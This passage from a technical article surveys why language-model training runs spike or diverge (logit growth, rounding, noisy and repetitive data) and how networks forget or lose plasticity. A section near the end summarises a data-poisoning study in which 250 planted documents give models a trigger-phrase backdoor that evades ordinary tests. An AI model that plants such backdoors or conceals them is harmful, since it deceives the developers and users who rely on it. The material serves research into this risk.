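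Another remedy is to raise $\epsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator, so that the denominator doesn't get too small, but a value that helps a small network during a spike could harm a large one. Bai and colleagues removed a spike in a small network by raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 0.1 just as the spike began. But when Wortsman and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ throughout, the loss diverged. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the result. Gradients in their larger models were so small that even the default $\epsilon$ dominated the denominator, which made the updates too small for some layers to learn properly.

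Clipping helps Adam with isolated outliers. With $\beta_2=0.999$, a single gradient 100 times the usual size makes the next step about 3.3 times as long as usual. After the average gradient recovers, the average squared gradient $v$ remains inflated, which keeps steps at about a third of their usual length for hundreds of updates. Clipping the gradient before it enters these averages prevents both effects. It does little against a slow build-up in which no single gradient is unusually large.

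### Attention logits that keep growing

Attention logits can grow slowly during training, because nothing limits the size of the learned matrices that produce the queries and keys. If the numbers in both matrices double, the logits quadruple.

Suppose a position can attend to two others, with logits of 2 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples the logits to 8 and 4, and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. Doubling both matrices again raises the logits to 32 and 16, and the second position's weight falls to about one in ten million. The gradient through the softmax is then almost zero, so the model can hardly learn to use the second position, even if that would improve its predictions.

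Zhai and colleagues (2023) named this concentration on a single position "attention entropy collapse" in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. It is unrelated to entropy collapse in reinforcement learning, which concerns the model's answers. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) saw attention logits grow while training an image model with 22 billion parameters, and fixed the problem with QK-norm.

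Wortsman and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and found the same growth in small models at high rates. Without QK-norm, larger models failed at lower learning rates than smaller ones, and their loss diverged slowly rather than spiking suddenly. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at 0.3.

They also tested whether large logits cause the loss to rise or only occur alongside the rise. In a model with 10 million parameters, they rescaled the queries and keys to force the largest logits to a chosen size. The loss got worse when the largest logits reached about 1,000. By 10,000, it was worse than the loss of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers. This is good evidence that large logits are harmful in themselves.

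However, softmax does not seem to cause the growth, because the logits also grew when Wortsman and colleagues replaced it with a function that treats each score separately. The queries and keys were getting longer rather than lining up more closely with each other. The concentration on one position therefore probably results from the growing weights, and a remedy should act on the queries and keys.

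QK-norm limits the size of the attention logits. In its basic form, it gives every query and key a length of $\sqrt{d_k}$, so their dot product can't exceed $d_k$. The logit is the dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so it can't exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for vectors with 64 components. Many versions multiply the normalised vectors by learned numbers, which can raise this limit, but larger weights in the query and key matrices can no longer raise the logits by themselves.

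In runs without QK-norm, every model whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. Wortsman and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest logits in smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model at that rate, it diverged. Marin rescued its 32-billion-parameter run with QK-norm, which fits this mechanism but can't on its own show that attention logits caused the spikes.

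### Output logits that drift

The output logits can also diverge, for a different reason. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token was the right one. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is right, the gradients are $-0.5$, $0.3$ and $0.2$. The gradients always add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one.

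Each token has its own row of weights in the output layer. The row's gradient is the gradient of that token's logit times the model's final hidden vector. The logit gradients add up to zero, so the row gradients do too, and plain gradient descent leaves the average row unchanged.

Adam breaks this balance because it divides each row's gradient by a running average of that row's gradient size. On the first step, the division leaves only the sign. In the example, where the final vector is just the number 1, the right token's logit rises by $\alpha$ and the other two fall by $\alpha$, so the average logit falls by $\alpha/3$. Later steps are less extreme, but common and rare tokens have very different gradient histories, so the balance does not return and all the logits can drift together over many steps.

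In exact arithmetic, this drift would do nothing. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The drift doesn't change the probabilities, the loss or its gradients. Chen and colleagues argue that it can still destroy a training run because of rounding.

Developers usually do most of the arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is fast but keeps only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. Logits of 0 and 1, for example, give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both logits drift down by 300, they become $-300$ and $-299$, but $-299$ rounds to $-300$ in BF16, so both probabilities become 0.5. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before applying softmax,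 but this can't restore a difference already lost to rounding.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size. They varied only the output layer's precision. "Mixed" BF16, the usual choice for large runs, stores the weights in the 32-bit format FP32 but multiplies in BF16. "True" BF16 also stores the output layer's weights and Adam's averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five runs developed a time-bomb spike, a late and lasting rise in the loss. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

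| Output layer | Rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed BF16 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| True BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits grew in the FP32 runs too, but those runs stayed stable. In BF16, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Since only the precision differed, the experiment shows fairly directly that rounding caused the runs with growing logits to fail, at least in these small models.

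Time-bomb spikes also appeared at 404 million parameters, where two runs at different learning rates looked almost the same for most of training before the one at the higher rate failed. A short trial run could easily miss this. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates and, in the time-bomb experiments, no weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights slightly towards zero. They say that weight decay delays the failure and that their findings may not fully apply to spikes in larger, more ordinary runs. They studied models of up to 1.4 billion parameters but tested precision only at 28 million.

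Each remedy acts at a different point. Computing the output layer in FP32 reduces the rounding, but this is slow and doubles the memory the logits take up. The z-loss instead adds a penalty to the loss, usually

$$10^{-4}\,(\ln Z)^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The z-loss penalty is about 0.0002 for the logits 0 and 1, and about 8.9 for $-300$ and $-299$. The second penalty is far larger than the loss itself, so training pushes the logits back long before they get that low. Wortsman and colleagues found that z-loss kept output logits from diverging in models without weight decay, at every size they tested.

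A more direct method is centring, which subtracts the average row of the output layer from every row after each step, keeping the average logit at zero. Without weight decay, centring would not change what the model learns if arithmetic were exact, so its benefit is hard to explain unless rounding is involved. The z-loss does change what the model learns, because $\ln Z$ also depends on how far apart the logits are.

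As a third option, Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer using gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and keeping Adam everywhere else. This preserves the zero-sum balance, which prevents the drift from starting.

All three methods prevented time-bomb spikes in the 28-million-parameter models. Chen and colleagues also ran a separate test, designed to provoke fast spikes, on 404-million-parameter models. At a peak learning rate of 0.1, Adam alone finished with a loss of 3.30, and the three methods finished between 3.16 and 3.19, with z-loss slightly ahead. At a rate of 0.3, Adam alone ended at 28.2, centring at 7.1 and z-loss at 6.6, while gradient descent on the output layer reached 3.17. The advantage of gradient descent therefore appears mainly at rates that developers would probably avoid anyway. With the output layer entirely in BF16, however,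 it prevented the late failure but learned more slowly and finished with a noticeably higher loss than the other two.

Gradient clipping wasn't enough to stop either kind of runaway logit. Wortsman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both clipped gradients at an overall size of 1 by default, and their models still diverged without other protection.

### Gradients that grow from layer to layer

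Each attention or feed-forward sublayer adds its output to its input, so the gradient flows back both around the sublayer and through it. The path through the sublayer can enlarge the gradient. If each sublayer enlarges it by at most a fraction $s$, then $N$ sublayers enlarge it by at most a factor of $(1+s)^N$. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, or 122 sublayers, so the gradient can grow to about 3.4 times its original size if $s$ is 1%, and about 385 times if $s$ is 5%.

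Based on this kind of calculation, *Spike No More* (Takase et al., 2025) recommends making each part's contribution small at the start of training and the vector on the direct path large. The vector's size matters because each part first normalises its input by dividing by the input's scale, and dividing by a small number enlarges the gradient.

Their argument assumes that a sudden growth in the gradient causes the spike, but the order may be the reverse. Bai and colleagues argue that Adam's effective learning rate crosses the limit first, which makes the gradient grow. A large gradient at the start of a spike fits both explanations. Gradients can also become too small, as they did in the larger models of Wortsman and colleagues. The vector reaching the final normalisation step in those models had probably grown, and dividing by its larger scale shrank the gradient for everything before it.

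Leaving learned scaling factors out of the normalisation steps can cause fast loss spikes. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of 162-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they had these factors. All five models without them had fast spikes, and all five with them trained smoothly. Many current models already have these factors, so their absence probably does not explain most spikes in current models.

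### Which mechanism is behind the spikes in the largest runs?

Nobody knows what makes the loss blow up, and some researchers think the theory has focused on the wrong thing. Tian and Paquette object that most of it deals with sharpness, a single number, and often with training that uses all the data at every step. They think random variation between batches matters much more. Their model is a simple linear one with a quadratic loss, so its curvature never changes. When trained on the full data, such a model can converge or diverge, but it cannot spike and recover as a network does at the edge of stability, whereas theirs did spike when trained on small random batches.

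Whether the loss spikes depends on how the curvature is spread across directions. Random differences between batches push the weights around, and these pushes accumulate. Their effects on the loss average out when many directions have similar curvatures, so the loss curve looks smooth. But if a few directions are much steeper than the rest, the loss jumps whenever the accumulated pushes point along them. Tian and Paquette controlled this with an exponent that sets how unequal the inputs are. Raising the learning rate led to divergence without spikes when the exponent was 0.3, while at 0.9 spikes appeared before divergence if the learning rate was close to its limit.

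The training text could therefore play a role. Word frequencies in natural language are very unequal. Tian and Paquette calculate that these frequencies correspond to an exponent of 0.5, the boundary above which their proof that the loss follows a smooth curve no longer applies. But text with the same word frequencies would have the same effect whether people or machines wrote it.

Tian and Paquette's simulation predicted bumps for the settings that caused spikes in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, but they acknowledge that it could not fully account for the size of the spikes in the total loss. They suspect that interactions between layers, and changes in curvature that the simulation leaves out, also play a part. Bai and colleagues likewise think that the shape of the loss and Adam's lag may contribute jointly.

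A successful remedy doesn't establish why the loss blew up, because the same remedy can fit several explanations. Lowering $\beta_2$ makes Adam respond sooner to growing gradients, but in Tian and Paquette's experiments it also changes how unequal the curvatures are. Another problem is that the controlled experiments stop at 4.8 billion parameters, far below the largest runs, and their models lack the expert layers involved in DeepSeek-V4's spikes.

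To separate the mechanisms in a large run, developers would have to restart from the same checkpoint repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Few can spare the resources to do that in the middle of a run.

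## Can human text itself set off a failure?

Along with articles and conversations, web crawlers pick up broken pages, strings of random characters, and the same phrase repeated hundreds of times. When the loss jumps, developers often suspect the text the model was training on at that moment. They can test this by training on the same text from a different checkpoint.

### Replaying the same text

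PaLM's developers tested this in 2022. The training loss of the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training. The developers got past each spike by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data around it, which suggested that the text was the cause. But when they replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, Chen and colleagues recount, the loss did not spike. The text therefore set off a spike only in combination with the weights and optimizer averages that the model had at the time.

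A loss spike in the K2-Horizon flagship run looks more like a problem with the text, because it recurred in the same place. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked, all starting between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

The K2 Team then rolled the run back further, to step 196,000. This time it passed the same point without a spike, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500. But spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900, and 200,520. The run got past the last of these only after another deeper rollback, to step 200,000.

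If the replays used the same batches, the text near step 199,540 can't have caused the spike on its own, because the model later trained on it five times without a spike. The text may still have contributed, since five spikes that start within five steps of each other are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the timing might also be explained by an instability that was already growing in the saved checkpoint and always takes about 40 steps to show up, whatever the text. *K2-Horizon* does not isolate the cause. Resuming from the original checkpoint with different text would help to tell the two explanations apart.

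### Repetitive text

Some developers have examined the text a model was training on when its loss spiked, and the most likely trigger seems to be repetition. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that batches with spikes often contained long runs of the same short sequence of tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with abnormally little variety, such as one token repeated across the model's whole context.

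The OLMo 2 developers also found that repetition did not reliably cause a spike. The same repeated sequence could set off a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data. It could set off a spike with the data in one order but not after reshuffling. Sequences linked to a spike also appeared in other batches that caused no spike.

Removing repetitive text made spikes less frequent on average in OLMo 2's training. The developers dropped every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row, and their training software ignored the loss on any such sequences that remained. However, the filter had no effect on slow growth in the size of the gradient, which suggests that the run had a second problem that repetitive text did not cause.

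*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with about 300 billion parameters, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. The model's developers skipped the update whenever they detected a spike and randomly returned the skipped text to later batches. If the spike persisted, they also lowered the learning rate for that step. They report that this reduced the harm from spikes and steadily improved benchmark scores. Returning the text makes sense only if most of it is harmless at another point in training, since text that was harmful in itself would cause another spike.

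### Skipping the trigger

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether removing the text that triggers a spike stops the spikes. They used small models prone to fast spikes, with high learning rates and no learned scaling factors in the normalisation steps. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, they skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state, but the loss soon spiked again on other text.

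Another attempted fix was to skip individual tokens. During a spike, a few tokens had losses above 100, and ignoring as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes from the loss curve. But the model learned less well, so this did not really solve the problem.

One example shows that the content of the text had little to do with the failure. At the peak of a spike in a 162-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found the worst prediction on held-out text in an ordinary English passage about a war commemoration. The model had to complete the word "Commandery" by predicting "ery" after "Command". It instead gave the unrelated fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on that one token was 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma and kept "ery" as the target, the loss fell to 12.7. Guessing at random among the model's 50,000 or so tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, but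 "ery" would be unusual after a comma, so a high loss is expected there.

Chen and colleagues got similar recoveries by changing other words in the passage, so the word "Command" is not unusual. They could not find a pattern in the tokens that caused trouble. They conclude that the instability is in the weights and the optimizer state, and that filtering out the text that triggers it treats a symptom. They deliberately made their models fragile, though, so text may play a bigger part in runs with ordinary settings.

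### Random tokens in clean text

The replay and skipping tests cover only text that a model reads for a few steps. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied bad text that is present throughout training. They added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on the mixture.

They drew each random token from a fixed list, called the noise vocabulary, with every token equally likely. In most experiments they inserted the random tokens between the real ones. At a noise share of 55%, for example, a document of 900 real tokens received 1,100 random ones. They also tried overwriting, in which random tokens replace real ones.

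Zhang and colleagues trained four models with the same design and the same 15% noise, changing only the random seed, and two of them diverged. Because chance affects the outcome, they trained 20 models with different seeds for each setting and reported the share that diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 steps in a row. A rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token has fallen by about 40%.

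None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged, at any model size, but many runs on text with enough noise did. Since the settings were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that bad data can cause divergence.

The type of noise made a large difference. In models with 540 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues varied the noise vocabulary from five tokens to all 200,000, and smaller vocabularies caused more divergence. The choice of the five tokens hardly mattered, since tokens that appeared millions of times in the clean text were about as harmful as tokens that never appeared. Inserting noise into the text was worse than overwriting text with it.

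The noise that was hardest to predict was the safest, which is surprising if noise does harm by being unpredictable. Even if a model could always predict where noise would appear, its average loss on a noise token couldn't fall below $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ with five possible tokens, or $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$ with the full vocabulary. Perhaps the model learns to skip noise it can recognise, and this pushes up the attention logits. Five recurring tokens are easy to recognise, and insertion leaves all the real text in place for a model that can skip the noise. This explanation would fit both results, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

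Larger models diverged more often at the same noise share, mainly because they were deeper. Zhang and colleagues found that widening 10-layer models from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had only a limited effect on stability. Models became much less stable as depth increased from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width, even though the largest had only 2.5 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters.

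With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model diverged in three of 20 runs (15%), compared with none of the 20 clean runs. This is the result closest to a realistic amount of noise, but if noise made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance that all three failures would fall among the noisy runs. The evidence that noise causes divergence comes mostly from the steady rise in failures at higher noise shares.

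### A separate signature, and the same remedy

Zhang and colleagues also compared the effects of noisy data with those of a high learning rate, which can make attention logits grow until training fails. They measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergences began. With clean text and high learning rates, settings became unstable once this logit passed about 4,000. With noisy text and a lower learning rate, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000, even when every run diverged. Both thresholds held for the other model sizes they checked. The weights also grew with the learning rate but not with the noise share.

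Zhang and colleagues suggest using the thresholds for diagnosis. If a run diverges with its largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000, the data is probably the cause. The thresholds describe settings rather than single runs, because above a threshold at least one of the 20 runs diverged but others could remain stable. The diagnosis may also be less reliable in practice, because Zhang and colleagues changed either the data or the learning rate, while a real run may have both somewhat noisy data and a learning rate that is a little too high. The thresholds also depend on when the logits are measured. Wortsman and colleagues' threshold for high learning rates was 10,000, but they measured at step 2,000 of a longer run.

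Zhang and colleagues tested QK-norm, which limits the size of attention logits, on 540-million-parameter models with noise shares from 30% to 70%. Without QK-norm, none of the runs diverged at 30% noise and all 20 diverged at 70%. With it, none diverged, even at 70%. Cleaning the data was still better where possible, because even the models that trained stably predicted real text less well the more noise they had trained on.

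These experiments show that noise can break a run, but it is hard to say how often this happens in practice. The noise was artificial, because collecting enough real noise from the web would have taken too much computing power. Most of the proportions of noise tested were also far higher than a developer would be likely to leave in a training set. The models had no QK-norm by default, and the peak learning rate of 0.0185 was high. On clean text, the 540-million-parameter model began to diverge at learning rates only about two or three times higher. Noise may be much less dangerous in a run with more stable settings.

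### Why another study found no collapse

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported a more reassuring result a year earlier in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random noise, and no run collapsed. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tests was about the same with 20% noise as with none.

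| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124 million parameters | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Noise share | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Noise vocabulary | about 50,000 tokens, with about 100 more frequent | five tokens in most experiments |
| Where the noise was | alongside the clean text | inside the documents |
| Runs that diverged | none | none to all 20, depending on the setting |

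Zhang and colleagues say that Ru and colleagues tested too narrow a type of noise, since they drew it from the full vocabulary. The placement of the noise probably matters too. Ru and colleagues explain their result by assuming that a passage of noise never looks like a passage of real text. If the noise share is $\alpha$, the total loss then splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{noise}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

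When noise and real text are in separate passages, the context indicates which kind the model is processing, so what it learns about noise need not interfere much with its predictions for real text. This no longer works if the noise is scattered through every document, because almost every context then contains both.

The two studies are broadly consistent. In the series that went up to 70% noise, none of Zhang and colleagues' 540-million-parameter runs diverged at 30%, even with the most harmful type of noise. Ru and colleagues used smaller models and less noise, of a milder type, so we would expect their runs to be stable. Their result is reassuring about stray pages of gibberish, but we can learn little from it about large, deep models.

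### Text that someone planted on purpose

A small amount of text can do much more damage if somebody designs it to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues added documents to a model's training data that taught it to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

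The experiments used 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Clean training text increased in proportion to model size, so the planted documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data. Yet 250 planted documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not, so their number mattered far more than their share. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

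This failure differs from divergence. Training finished normally, and the models wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent, so the loss curve and ordinary tests would probably not reveal the problem. The researchers describe the gibberish as a collapse in the range of text the model generates, but the model learned to produce it as a task. QK-norm would have no obvious effect, because nothing in the network is growing out of control.

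Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one added during fine-tuning. But the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot, and they don't know whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

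Text planted by an attacker is the best example of a few human-made documents causing a failure by themselves. But it works because of what the model learns from the documents, and the attacker could use a machine to write them. Low-quality social media posts may also change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. Either kind of text can have its effect while the loss looks normal.

### Trigger or cause?

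For fast spikes, the text looks more like a trigger than an underlying cause. The batches that set off PaLM's spikes were harmless when training started from other checkpoints, and in Chen and colleagues' models, new triggers appeared when the old ones were gone. The trigger doesn't have to be text, either. In the *COPUS* runs, the most visible spikes came when the batch size increased. The learning rate rose with it, and Adam's slow-moving second-moment average took a few steps to catch up.

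Loss spikes also occur in models that don't learn from human prose. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss of a model trained on molecules jumped and did not recover by itself. The developers could not trace the jumps to any particular training example. They stabilised training mainly by lowering $\beta_2$ and moving a normalisation step.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, the clean runs were stable and the noisy runs were not, so by any ordinary standard the noise caused the divergence. The state of the network depends on the data, because the network gets its weights by training on it. Although a single strange batch can do little to a stable network, strange text in every batch may gradually make the network unstable. QK-norm then prevents the failure by limiting the size of the attention logits, even though the noise is still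 in the data.

This evidence does not show that human authorship is the problem. Random tokens bear little resemblance to human writing, and computers generate many of the random-looking strings on the web, such as hash codes. The K2 Team also warns that synthetic text easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns at the scale of trillions of tokens, and the team had to filter out passages in which the generating model had got stuck in a loop. Replacing human text with machine text to avoid spikes could therefore introduce more of the repetitive sequences that the OLMo 2 developers found in their spiking batches.

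## What happens to a network that keeps learning?

A network that learns from an endless stream of data can get worse even if its loss never diverges. It may lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or it may lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. A translation model that gets worse at French while it trains on Finnish is forgetting. A model that has trained on twenty languages and needs far more text to learn the next one than a fresh model would has lost plasticity.

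### How new training overwrites old

A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Let its output be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Both weights start at zero, and the network trains on A until it gets A right, then on B.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
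| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Training on A and B together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss on B falls smoothly to zero, so the loss curve shows no sign of a problem while the answer to A goes from right to badly wrong. The last row shows that the network has enough capacity for both tasks. But the gradient from B contains no information about A, so training on B can change a weight that the answer to A depends on. Mixing some old examples into the new training, which is known as replay, restores that information.

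In language models, much of the forgetting seems to happen in the output weights of tokens that the new text hardly uses. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces this to the Adam optimizer. A token that never appears in the new text still gets a tiny push downwards at every position, and Adam turns these pushes into full-sized steps because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The paper tested a one-line change to the optimizer in eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings that trained stably. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%.

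### Networks that stop learning

Researchers measuring loss of plasticity need a long series of equally difficult tasks, because otherwise a falling score could simply mean that the tasks got harder. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built such a series from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 classes gave about half a million possible pairs. The network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. It kept its weights between tasks, except those of the output layer, which were reset to zero for each new task.

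On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it did worse. Dohare and colleagues saw the same pattern with many other designs and settings, though the decline started at different times.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode.

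This is strong evidence that the failure can happen without human data, because the robot learned only from its own movements and a reward for walking. The data still changed as the robot's behaviour changed, which may partly explain the failure. Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a language model's answers, but through a different mechanism.

### What goes wrong inside

One suspected cause is dead units. A common type of unit outputs $\max(0,\,wx+b)$. Suppose its input $x$ is always between 0 and 1, and training has pushed $w$ to 1 and $b$ to −2. Then $wx+b$ is never above −1, so the unit outputs 0 for every input. Small changes to $w$ or $b$ don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the unit can't recover unless its inputs change.

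Dohare and colleagues counted dead units in networks trained on a series of 800 tasks, which all used the same 60,000 handwritten digits but put the pixels in a new order each time. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units died. With Adam, the share levelled off at around 60%, and accuracy on new tasks fell substantially. Because the digits were the same in every task, these problems came from either the changing pixel order or the length of training.

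The weights also grew, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured the variety of a layer's activity by its effective rank. The activity splits into independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_k$, and

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer is little more useful for learning the next task than a single unit would be.

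These three changes probably don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made that loss worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces the units that contribute least. It keeps a running score $u$ for each unit, based on the unit's output $h$ and its outgoing weights $w_k$:

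$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Every so often, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes the outgoing weights. New units start with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects them from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is rare. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

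Continual backpropagation kept the image networks learning and the robot walking, although for the robot Dohare and colleagues combined it with a mild penalty on large weights. They claim in their abstract that only methods that keep adding random variation maintain plasticity indefinitely. Their results make that look too strong, because penalizing large weights was enough by itself to keep the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though it did not fully solve the problem on the scrambled digits.

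### When more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

A version of this problem occurs when developers fine-tune a language model after a very long pretraining run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, to follow instructions. The copies trained on more text were better before fine-tuning, but afterward the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the copy with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on some standard benchmarks. Its overall performance was roughly level with that of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

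Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the damage eventually outweighed what the extra training had gained.

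A simplified linear model shows how this can happen. During pretraining, it learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the error by $\sigma^2$, but noise can then damage what was learned, which adds $c\,\sigma$ to the error, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. If $c$ is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds back 1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.1 lowers it by 0.01 but adds 0.05, so the total error increases.

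Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the damage to the learning rate, which developers usually lower during pretraining. Lower rates let a network drift into regions of higher curvature, as Cohen and colleagues found, and the same fine-tuning step does more harm there. Their best example is SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. The amount it forgot after fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall.

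The timing is fairly convincing evidence, though Rofin and colleagues accept that it is correlational. They estimated curvature by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, which is close to Springer and colleagues' test of sensitivity, so the two explanations overlap a good deal. The falling learning rate is unlikely to explain all of the damage, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small models and still found more damage after longer training.

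Overtraining may not be a loss of plasticity. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as too plastic, because they change easily and forget more. That fits the lower benchmark scores, but the weaker instruction following looks more like trouble learning the new task.

Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still works. In four one-billion-parameter models, lower rates preserved more of the models' general abilities even when the fine-tuning loss ended up the same.

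### Does scale solve the problem?

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be immune, or these may not have been trained for long enough. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* that scale only delays the problem.

The researchers trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

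At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster. Later, all of them got slower. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The onset roughly followed

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts an onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for 7 billion, which agrees reasonably well with what Springer and colleagues saw at both sizes.

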